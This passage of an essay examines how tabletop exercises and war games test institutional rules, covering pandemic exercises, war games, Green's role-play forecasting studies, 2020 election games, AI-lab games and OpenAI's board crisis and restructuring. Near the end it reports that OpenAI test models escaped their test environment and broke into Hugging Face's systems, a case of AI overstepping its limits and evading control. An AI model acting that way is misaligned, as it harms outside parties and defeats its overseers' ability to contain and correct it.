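| No effective plans to protect vulnerable people | A sample of 12 exercises didn't mention their particular needs | Plans still missing | Missed |

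The draft bill is encouraging for people who test charters, because it shows that officials could repair a text even while larger projects stalled. Most flaws in a charter need only new wording and the agreement of those who will sign it, whereas spare hospital capacity costs a lot of money. But the national influenza strategy was also a text, and although officials recognised in 2018 that it needed updating, they still hadn't updated it when the pandemic began.

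### Why the exercises missed lockdowns

Exercise Alice involved a new coronavirus but only 50 cases. Exercise Cygnus involved a national catastrophe, but the disease was influenza, and the exercise started too late in the outbreak for participants to try to stop the virus from spreading. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease on a national scale. Officials already had part of the answer, because participants in Alice had discussed the legal right to restrict people's movements. This missed connection is the argument for testing pairs of disturbances.

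Exercises can also make people too confident that the next emergency will resemble the one they practised. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that years of planning for influenza may have shaped what officials expected and left them unprepared for other viruses. If this hypothesis is right, a board that has rehearsed a founder's sudden death several times may handle a founder's slow decline worse than a board that has rehearsed nothing.

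On the other hand, *Leveraging International Influenza Surveillance Systems and Programs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that earlier planning and exercises helped laboratories, health workers and emergency centres cooperate, and that countries quickly adapted their influenza plans to COVID-19. This seems plausible, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of the exercises from that of the plans, training and money that came with them.

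### Crimson Contagion and the time left for repairs

American officials ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion in 2019. City of Chicago (2019) lists an internal tabletop at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in January, a second tabletop for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and a four-day functional exercise in August. In a functional exercise, people carry out some of their emergency duties instead of only describing them. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus from China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

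One flaw was that states had trouble asking the federal government for supplies, because the process was neither standardised nor well understood. People who read only their own agency's instructions could have missed this problem, because it arose when several agencies tried to use the process together.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) recorded the findings in October, before Covid-19. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. These flaws therefore also count as found but not fixed, although officials had only about three months before the virus reached the United States, while British officials had more than three years after Cygnus. Three months was too short to rebuild national stockpiles, but it might have been enough to agree on one way for states to request supplies.

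Secrecy made inaction easier in both countries. Only eight of 42 local emergency planning groups took part in Cygnus, and the Local Government Association got the report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The association didn't learn of Alice until 2022. In the United States, HHS released its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) in September 2020 in response to a freedom-of-information request. People who would have suffered from the flaws, and so had good reason to complain about delays, often didn't know what the exercises had found.

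The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended publishing a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan stating who would take each step. It also wanted outside experts to challenge the design of exercises and ask "what if" questions. In June 2025, the government was still reporting on its progress in holding regular exercises and publishing their findings (UK Government, 2025).

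Charter drafters can agree that nobody signs until each finding from the tabletop has led to an amendment or a written reason for leaving the text alone. This gives a founder who is impatient to sign a reason to get the findings resolved. If the drafters sign first and leave the problems for later, they will need to name someone who can still force a change after the founder has lost interest.

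## War games with opposing players

Players in a war game have conflicting goals and move against opponents who can respond. The person playing an ambitious chief executive wins by outwitting the safety committee, which would gain them nothing in a tabletop exercise. Somebody therefore has a reason to look for the weakest clause in the draft, and the organisers don't have to think of every trick themselves. They do have to decide what each move achieves, a task called adjudication, and a careless umpire can spoil the whole test by doing it badly.

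### One turn of a game

An example game uses the second draft of the invented charter and begins shortly before the terms of three of the committee's four doubters end. The player acting as chief executive has private instructions to get a model released within the year. Other players represent the committee, the board of directors and the staff, each with their own goals.

In a matrix game, a common format for policy questions, players argue for their moves instead of looking up results in a table. The player for the chief executive nominates nobody for the three seats and argues that the move will work because the charter sets no deadline, the directors are busy, and the committee can't nominate anyone itself. The player for the committee objects that the directors would notice the empty seats and demand names.

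The umpire turns these arguments into odds. The rules below come from an exercise that *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) used to study adjudication. Players first state their own chance of success, here 60%. The umpire subtracts this from 100, divides by five and adds one, which gives a target of 9 on a 20-sided die. Each argument in favour adds one to the roll and each argument against subtracts one, up to a limit of three, so the chief executive gets a bonus of 2. The player rolls a 10, which becomes 12 and beats the target, so the seats stay empty.

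The next turn starts with only three members left, and the two loyal ones can approve a release. The remaining doubter might appeal to the directors, and the staff might talk to a journalist. The chief executive has to get the vote through before either succeeds.

Epstein reports a case with the same numbers. Under the written rules, a player who claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10 succeeded. A different umpire, free to set the target, chose 12 and added no bonus, so the same roll failed. In effect, the first umpire gave the move a 70% chance and the second gave it 45%. In the invented game, the second umpire might believe that directors fill vacancies promptly. The charter would then survive only because of that belief, but the drafters would think it had survived on its own merits.

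Written rules don't remove the problem. The player's own estimate sets the target in this exercise, so anyone who claims a 90% chance of success needs to roll only 3 or higher. A player who is good at exploiting charters will soon learn to inflate these estimates.

### The umpire's influence

Umpires have argued for two centuries about how to decide the results of players' moves. Prussian officers in the 1820s used dice and tables, but by the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Modern handbooks describe both methods, along with a compromise in which rules set the result and the umpire may overrule it. Epstein cites the war-gaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who thinks it is a mistake to treat umpires as impartial, because whoever decides what moves achieve is the dominant player.

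Some remedies are easy to apply. Umpires can write down the reason for each ruling, take turns in the role, and let the players examine the record afterwards. Several people can also estimate the odds separately, reveal their estimates at the same time, and use the median, so one eccentric guess has little effect.

Charter testers have a further advantage over soldiers, because they can separate rulings on what the text allows from rulings on how people would behave. A lawyer should read the draft to settle whether the chief executive may leave seats empty, rather than leaving that question to dice. Testers can only guess whether the directors would tolerate it. If the text permits a harmful move, the drafters should treat that as a finding even when the dice made the move fail.

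### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case of organisers setting aside a surprising result is Millennium Challenge, which the American armed forces held in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million, involved more than 13,000 people and combined computer simulation with live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. The Blue side represented American forces with new technology and new planning methods.

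Blue sent Red an ultimatum and expected to listen in on Red's communications. Van Riper sent his messages by motorcycle and attacked first. A mass of missiles overwhelmed the fleet's defences while small boats joined the attack. In the simulation, 16 warships sank, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. They restricted how Red could use its air defences and stopped it from firing on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and Blue won. The military's own report later acknowledged that the organisers had restricted Red so much that the ending was in effect scripted.

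The organizers had a reason to restart the game. Thousands of real troops were available for only a few weeks, and the organizers would have learned very little from a game that ended at the beginning. Some defenders also argue that the simulation had put the fleet unrealistically close to the coast. Neither point justifies restricting Red in the second run and then treating Blue's victory as evidence that the new methods worked.

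Charter testers will face the same temptation if a player takes over the company in the first ten minutes. They can reasonably reset the game to see how the other clauses perform, but they should still report the takeover as a flaw. The founders who commissioned the game shouldn't be able to change its rules halfway through.

Companies also ignore unwelcome results. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The outcome contradicted their beliefs so sharply that they ignored it. A manager later said that it had proved correct and that ignoring it had cost the company money.

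### How well role-players predict real conflicts

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong have produced the best evidence on whether acting out a conflict can predict its outcome. They disguised real disputes and gave each student one role to read. Groups of students then negotiated in character, usually for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The researchers compared each group's decision with the real one. Other people read the same material and picked the most likely decision from a list.

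In Green's first comparison, of six conflicts, role-players were right 64% of the time, game theorists 37% and students using their own judgement 28%. Picking at random would have scored 27%. Critics suggested that he had chosen conflicts that didn't suit game theory, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three of a kind that game theorists had studied. He also dropped one of the original six. The percentages of correct forecasts for the resulting eight were:

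| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
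| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

These figures come from 105 role-plays, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists and 354 forecasts by students. The most common result of the role-plays was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, whereas the game theorists' most common forecast was correct for three. A single role-play was still wrong nearly four times in ten, so anyone who wants a forecast should run several. Someone looking for flaws in a charter should pay more attention to unusual results, because a takeover in even one game in ten can expose a flaw.

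Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* found that experts relying on their own judgement did little better than novices. Imagining the other side's position hardly helped either. In Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking*, postgraduates at a naval school who did this were right 31% of the time and students 33%, against 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. This is a good reason for drafters to hold a game even if they have already asked themselves what a hostile chief executive would do.

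These results call for caution because eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green chose ones for which he could find information. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists he invited to the first study took part, and they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Nothing suggests that they built formal models, so the experiments tested the forecasts of game theorists more than game theory itself. The forecasters also chose from short lists of possible decisions, and the researchers had drawn up most of these lists after the conflicts ended.

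*Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) reports an objection by the economist Gary Bolton that designing a good role-play requires knowledge of game theory. By contrast, Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the comparison was biased in favour of the game theorists, so role-play's true advantage was probably larger. But Armstrong had collected much of the role-play data, and Green found no comparable research by anyone else. Independent replication would be more useful than further argument between the critics.

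The conflict that Green excluded, because its two sides never met, is relevant to companies that make dangerous products. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its drugs, and the people taking the drug weren't represented in the role-play. It was the only conflict in which game theorists predicted the decision more accurately than role-players, with 84% correct against 76%. Green suggests that the directors acted out of self-interest, much as standard economic theory assumes. Directors deciding on a risky AI release are in a similar position, because the public takes no part in the decision, so drafters may not need a role-play to predict that the directors will act out of self-interest.

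### The disputed election of 2020

In June 2020 the Transition Integrity Project used war games to test the rules of US presidential succession before a real dispute began. Its report, *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020), describes four matrix games covering the weeks between the November election and the inauguration on 20 January. An organiser explained in The American Interest's *Getting from November to January* (2020) that this period had received less attention than the security of the vote.

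The 67 players included former governors, campaign managers, journalists and officials from both parties. Seven teams of two or three people represented the Trump campaign, the Biden campaign, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. Teams could try anything, and the umpires decided what worked based on the players' arguments and rolls of the dice.

Each game began with a different election result. In the first, the outcome was unclear, and in the second, Biden won comfortably. In the third, Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote, and in the fourth, Biden won narrowly. The first and third games ended with two people claiming the presidency on inauguration day. Biden took office in the other two.

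The real result lay somewhere between the second and fourth games. Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, but a change of about 43,000 votes across three states would have produced a tie. The players had anticipated much of what followed:

| In the games | In reality, up to 20 January 2021 |
|---|---|
| The Trump team cast doubt on the result in all four games | Trump alleged widespread fraud and refused to accept defeat |
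| Legislatures in Michigan and Pennsylvania agreed to send rival electors | Trump's supporters in seven states signed rival certificates, but no legislature or governor adopted them |
| Republican officials claimed that the vice-president could choose which electors to accept | Trump pressed Vice-President Mike Pence to reject electors, and Pence refused |
| The attorney general, William Barr, acted to stop the counting of ballots | Barr authorised investigations, then announced that he had seen no fraud that could have changed the result |
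| The Biden team usually relied on mass protests | Officials certified the results, and courts rejected almost all of the more than 60 lawsuits |
| Rival demonstrators clashed in the streets | A crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and interrupted the count |
| Trump pardoned or prepared to pardon relatives, associates and himself | Trump pardoned several associates and his son-in-law's father, but not himself |

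The claim about the vice-president meets the strict standard for foresight, because the Transition Integrity Project published it five months beforehand and named both the event and the rule. The Twelfth Amendment requires the vice-president to open the states' certificates but doesn't specify who counts the votes. The players weren't the first to notice such gaps. The project's report cites the legal scholar Edward Foley, who had already written two books on disputed elections.

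The games were much better at showing what Trump would try than whether others would let him. The players representing Republican officials and political appointees mostly supported him without dissent. In reality, Pence, Barr and several Republican state officials refused to go along with him at decisive moments. The organisers had encouraged aggressive play, and they acknowledged that the rules might have rewarded partisanship. They also had too few players who knew state politics. The games couldn't show how effective the courts would be, because the organisers deliberately left out the details of legal strategy.

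None of the four summaries describes a crowd breaking into the Capitol. The players expected violence, but they mostly imagined it at demonstrations. They also overestimated how much Trump's behaviour would depend on the margin of victory. In the game with a comfortable Biden win, the Trump team soon gave up contesting the result and turned to pardons and business deals. The real Trump did not give up, even though he lost by more than in the narrow game.

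Publishing the games opened them to political attack. Judicial Watch's *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020), a bulletin by a conservative campaign group, presented them as a plan for seizing power. The third game gave critics material for such attacks because the Biden team had encouraged western states to secede. Miller and Rosenblum had warned that opponents could use a leaked pre-mortem in the same way.

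Congress repaired the rules in December 2022 with the Electoral Count Reform Act. It limits the vice-president to a ceremonial role and makes one official in each state, normally the governor, responsible for certifying the electors. An objection to a state's votes now needs the support of a fifth of each house, rather than one member of each. In a full Senate, that is 20 senators. The better supported of the two objections in January 2021 won only seven senators' votes. Congress also allowed preparations for a transition to begin even if neither candidate has conceded.

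The games probably had little influence on this law. The project advised officials, campaigners and journalists on how to get through the crisis and recommended later limits on presidential power, but it did not propose rewriting the rules for counting electoral votes. Legal scholars had been criticising those rules for years, but the flaw the players had found stayed in place until somebody tried to exploit it, and the attack on the Capitol gave Congress a much stronger reason to act.

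### Games about AI developers

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented war game about the companies that build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, which represent governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and the designers found that much shorter versions didn't work.

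*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to make the situation less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to keep them intact. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

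Forty-three games is a respectable number for war gaming, but the evidence comes from facilitators' observations. Several facilitators had also designed the game, and their rules determined how quickly AI advanced and what happened when it went wrong. Races may keep ending badly because of the players' incentives or because of the designers' assumptions. Running the same game with different assumptions about the danger would show which patterns persist.

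In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of a leading AI company and the AI systems themselves. The group had run about 25 of these games by the time it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It says the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium because the players follow their roles' incentives. That makes the exercise a useful companion to the group's written scenarios. There seems to be no published study of how often the games end in a treaty, a race or a disaster.

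As published, neither game tests a company's charter or lets a player control its board or trust. A company acts as a single team or through its leader, so directors can't outvote the chief executive, trustees can't resign, and players don't have to work out who appoints a replacement. The games therefore can't show whether a structure like Anthropic's or OpenAI's would survive a bad successor, capture or deadlock.

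Intelligence Rising comes closer to testing treaties, because players try to get round the agreements they have made, but they invent those agreements during the game. Forethought's draft treaty would be better to test, since it already specifies votes, shares and kill switches. One player could represent a new American president who wants to seize the project, and another could offer to buy shares from a wavering founder.

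A charter game could be even smaller, with five people playing the chief executive, a trustee, an independent director, a large investor and the head of safety, and a lawyer as umpire. The organisers might offer a cash prize to any player who takes control without violating the charter. Students did well enough in Green's experiments that the drafters needn't recruit real executives, but players should get enough time to read the charter closely.

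### Language models as players

Language models can play far more games than people can. Organisers may struggle to assemble the same officials twice, but they can change one clause and have models replay the game hundreds of times. It is less clear how closely the models' choices resemble people's.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war when they chose their own goals, and again when the researchers gave one country extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson contrast these results with a study by Kenneth Payne, in which models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations.

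The two studies differed in more than the players' goals. League and Dawson let models describe any action, while Payne gave them a menu. League and Dawson also ran only a few games of each kind, and they admit that they can't tell which difference mattered. Still, their result is a reason not to treat a model's behaviour as a forecast. If testers tell a model to take over a company and it succeeds, they learn that the charter leaves a route open, but not how likely a real chief executive is to use it.

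Models may also be too agreeable to play a divided board. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models' simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and telling the models to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A charter test would be useless if a model playing a hostile successor behaved just like one playing a friendly successor.

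Those models are now very old, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. Testers can check by having a model play the same post twice, once as the founders' trusted colleague and once as somebody who resents the safety committee. If the model plays both characters the same way, the testers need a better model or a human player.

Government agencies have begun to run war games that mix people and language models. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes games in which people play alongside or against characters run by the models. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about an Arctic crisis that tested whether an AI adversary could behave credibly as a state. It was held in November 2025 with defence attachés from NATO countries. Credibility is a modest standard, because an adversary can seem credible by doing what experts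 expect, and the experts in Green's research predicted conflicts little better than chance.

### Language models as umpires

If models play hundreds of games, people won't have time to umpire them all, so models will probably do that too. To test how consistently models rule, Epstein took 378 moves from nine games and had two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on them again under different procedures, with every die roll kept the same.

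When the models started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it based on the arguments, a second run by the same model changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When they set the target themselves, a second run changed 14% to 16%. Replacing one model with the other added only about three percentage points to this, and that difference is uncertain because there were nine games. The choice of procedure therefore affected the umpire's consistency more than the choice of model affected the results.

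A panel of four models didn't settle the matter. It changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Someone who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of these changes. Which moves succeed matters for a charter, because a chief executive emptying a committee has different consequences from a journalist getting an interview.

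Epstein measured consistency and did not try to establish which rulings were correct. A model that always ruled as if directors would do their duty would be perfectly consistent and could still hide every route to capture. The moves also came from a fixed script for a single exercise, so the experiment doesn't show how an early ruling would change the rest of a game.

Epstein recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One of the original exercise's published findings depended on only 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often it appeared. A verdict on a charter may depend on a single ruling, such as that the directors would step in before the loyal members voted. The drafters could replay the game with the opposite ruling. If the chief executive then takes control, they should add a deadline for nominations instead of relying on the directors.

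## OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 and its redesign in 2025

In the published war games about AI companies, nobody plays a director who can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him four days later. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. A jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

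OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When it needed investors' money, it added a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Not For Private Gain lists a cap on investors' profits among the safeguards of that structure, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so investors couldn't vote them out.

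By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority required four votes, so the three outsiders could dismiss Altman only if Sutskever joined them.

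### Four days in November

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he explains that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

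In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field reconstructs the following days from testimony and text messages. On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They announced the dismissal the next day, saying only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and removed Brockman from the board.

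Murati didn't defend the decision in public. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve, and didn't see that it needed her own support. By Sunday night the directors were replacing her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Murati's texts with Altman indicate that she had meanwhile rehired him.

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman, and more than 750 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too.

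After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three remaining directors still had a majority and could lawfully have kept Altman out. Instead the board agreed to reinstate him, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat, Fortune (2024) reported.

### What a test would have needed

The charter let the directors dismiss the chief executive, and nobody stopped them. It didn't cover what came next, when other people decided whether the company would keep operating. Because staff could resign, Microsoft could hire them, and investors could press for Altman's return, the directors' legal power was enough to remove Altman or to keep the company together, but not both.

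Toner recalled a lawyer warning her during the crisis that Altman's dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her duties if she didn't resign. She replied that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission", according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which this would be true, but that the 2023 crisis was not one of them. A tester could have asked the directors years earlier whether destroying the company could ever serve its mission, when no one's job depended on the answer.

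A tester could have found this flaw in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, without predicting the events of November 2023. If the tester had recorded that a dishonest chief executive was no great danger "because the board can dismiss him", the next step would have been to ask what a dismissal depends on. It works only if someone is willing to take over, enough staff stay, and the money and computing power keep coming. Removing each of these conditions in turn produces three scenarios, and the real crisis combined the first two.

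The tester would also have had to list powers from outside the charter, such as the staff's freedom to leave and Microsoft's ability to employ them. These powers were more dangerous together because Nadella's job offer made the staff's threat to resign much easier to carry out. Without another employer, the 750 people who threatened to leave would have been risking their salaries and shares.

A tabletop exercise would have needed someone to play the interim chief executive and a facilitator to ask them, "Will you tell the staff why the board did this?" A war game would have needed a player whose goal was to protect Microsoft's investment. Both should have started with Sam Altman's dismissal, because testers who end a scenario there will conclude that the charter worked.

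Finding the flaw would have been easier than fixing it. The charter could have named an emergency successor from outside the chief executive's circle, or let the board suspend a chief executive during an inquiry. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit its staff for six months after a dismissal, although Microsoft might have refused. Staff could still have joined other companies, because California law voids nearly all agreements that prevent employees from working for a competitor. The drafters might reasonably have left the flaw in, but the directors would have known from the test that they had to win over the staff before dismissing a chief executive.

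### What the directors had prepared for

The directors did prepare for resistance from Altman himself. Sutskever sent his memo only to the outside directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it in a self-deleting email. This secrecy helped the directors reach a vote, but it also kept them from asking employees or Microsoft how they would react. People who test a charter before adopting it can ask such questions, because they aren't accusing anyone yet.

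The directors also named a successor, Murati, in the document that dismissed Altman, but there is no sign that they had secured her public support or had a second candidate ready. Sutskever said that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He didn't know which side had suggested it, and the talks ended quickly. Directors with a firm succession plan would have been unlikely to consider handing the company to a rival within two days.

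Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". He had judged whether removing Altman was feasible by counting votes on the board. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo suggested that the directors speak to several other people about Altman, but he couldn't recall discussing this suggestion with the directors and hadn't spoken to those people himself.

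An outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed the dismissal for the new board. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the firm concluded a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, led to the decision. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review adds that the directors acted within their powers, gave key stakeholders no advance notice, and did not anticipate that the dismissal would destabilise the company. These findings fit Sutskever's account, although the summary came from the board that replaced those directors.

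Toner and McCauley also testified about the dismissal at the trial (Fortune, 2026). Nothing in the published accounts of their testimony shows that the directors had planned for a staff revolt or for Microsoft's intervention, though they may have discussed these dangers privately.

There is also no evidence that anyone else had named the flaw beforehand. Legal scholars have since described how founders, business partners and employees with shares can overpower directors who are supposed to protect a mission. But *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites only works from December 2023 or later for these pressures. This flaw counts as missed under the standard that a warning must be dated and name both the event and the rule.

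### The attorneys general as outside questioners

OpenAI's next restructuring gave outsiders a chance to question a charter before it took effect. The company first proposed becoming a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in his state.

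The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. Critics such as Not For Private Gain were campaigning for the same thing, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit. But they had leverage the campaigners lacked, because OpenAI wanted them to agree not to object. The attorneys general had found a route by which the nonprofit would lose control, and the new draft closed it.

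Jennings named three worries. Her announcement and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contain the conditions that answer them:

| Worry | Main conditions | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' interests might dilute the safety mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. A committee of the nonprofit can halt releases. | Who decides whether an issue concerns safety? |
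| The nonprofit might lose control of the company | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It must approve a sale of the company, a change of mission or new shares that could elect directors. | Can the nonprofit give this control away? |
| The nonprofit might get too little from the deal | It gets free access to the company's research, technology and staff. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. | Will the nonprofit's directors press the company for more if they also sit on its board? |

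The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. The memorandum calls its power to appoint directors "sole" but not its power to remove them, which is consistent with Not For Private Gain's description of the removal power as non-exclusive. If another stockholder removed a director, the foundation could still choose the replacement.

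The Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require precautions, including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He has the right to attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

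Halting a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so the committee can use this power without putting the company at risk. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites Kolter's testimony that the committee formally requested two delays and met no pushback. This is the best public evidence that the redesign works, although nobody has disclosed which models were involved or what worried the committee.

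Neither the announcement nor the memorandum sets out scenarios like ICANN's, and none of their conditions deals with the step that defeated the board in 2023. They don't name an emergency successor or cover what happens if most of the staff threaten to leave. The attorneys general knew about the crisis, so they may have concluded that no agreement could solve this problem. If the foundation replaces the company's directors to remove its chief executive, employees and investors will still be able to resist in the same way.

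The conditions also depend on the committee getting the right information. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack.

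Under the memorandum, the committee might not have known for two reasons. Kolter is entitled to whatever the company shares with its own board, so staff needn't tell him what they don't tell the board. And the models hadn't been released, so the committee's explicit power to halt releases didn't apply. Its broader right to approve actions on safety might have covered the test, but the contract that defines this right isn't public. If the drafters had tested the memorandum against a scenario in which staff withhold information, they would probably have required staff to report serious incidents directly to the committee.

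### The same people on both boards

Critics still object that the foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards that summer, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. To replace the company's whole board, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves from it.

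The California memorandum answers this objection partly through duties and training. Directors who sit on both boards must take an annual course on what they owe to each, but the course is a rather weak safeguard because the company's chief compliance officer helps to teach it. The mission-only rule is a better safeguard because it binds both the company's board and the foundation's, so directors must ignore profit whenever they vote on a safety question. This works if directors recognise that a question is about safety and can disregard what a delay would cost. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, doubted this when she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

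Some overlap between the two boards also has a benefit, because directors who know a company well are less likely to misjudge its staff as badly as the old board did. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner and McCauley rarely spoke to him in 2023 before the discussions about Altman. But a foundation can stay informed by sending observers to the company's board, as OpenAI's does with Kolter, without giving the same people votes on both boards.

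The attorneys general required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who is a non-voting observer at the company and sits on the safety committee. He clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who serve only on the foundation's board. California's condition refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to Kolter, which, read strictly, means someone who was already a director in October 2025. Bonta may well be satisfied with Christiano, but testers look for this kind of mismatch.

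Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The research on dissent suggests that someone who really holds this view, as he does, will be more useful than a devil's advocate assigned to argue for it. He and Kolter can have the most influence on the committee, which decides on releases, and much less on the full board, which chooses the company's directors.

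Staffing is another obstacle. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the foundation had no chief executive in September 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". If most of the foundation's directors share his view, they could neglect its powers even if no one has deliberately captured it.

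### Ben & Jerry's and less congenial successors

Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, worry that directors who protect a mission may do too much as well as too little. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for such directors who can override investors and choose their own successors. They know of only three companies with a built-in conflict between these guardians and investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

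When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

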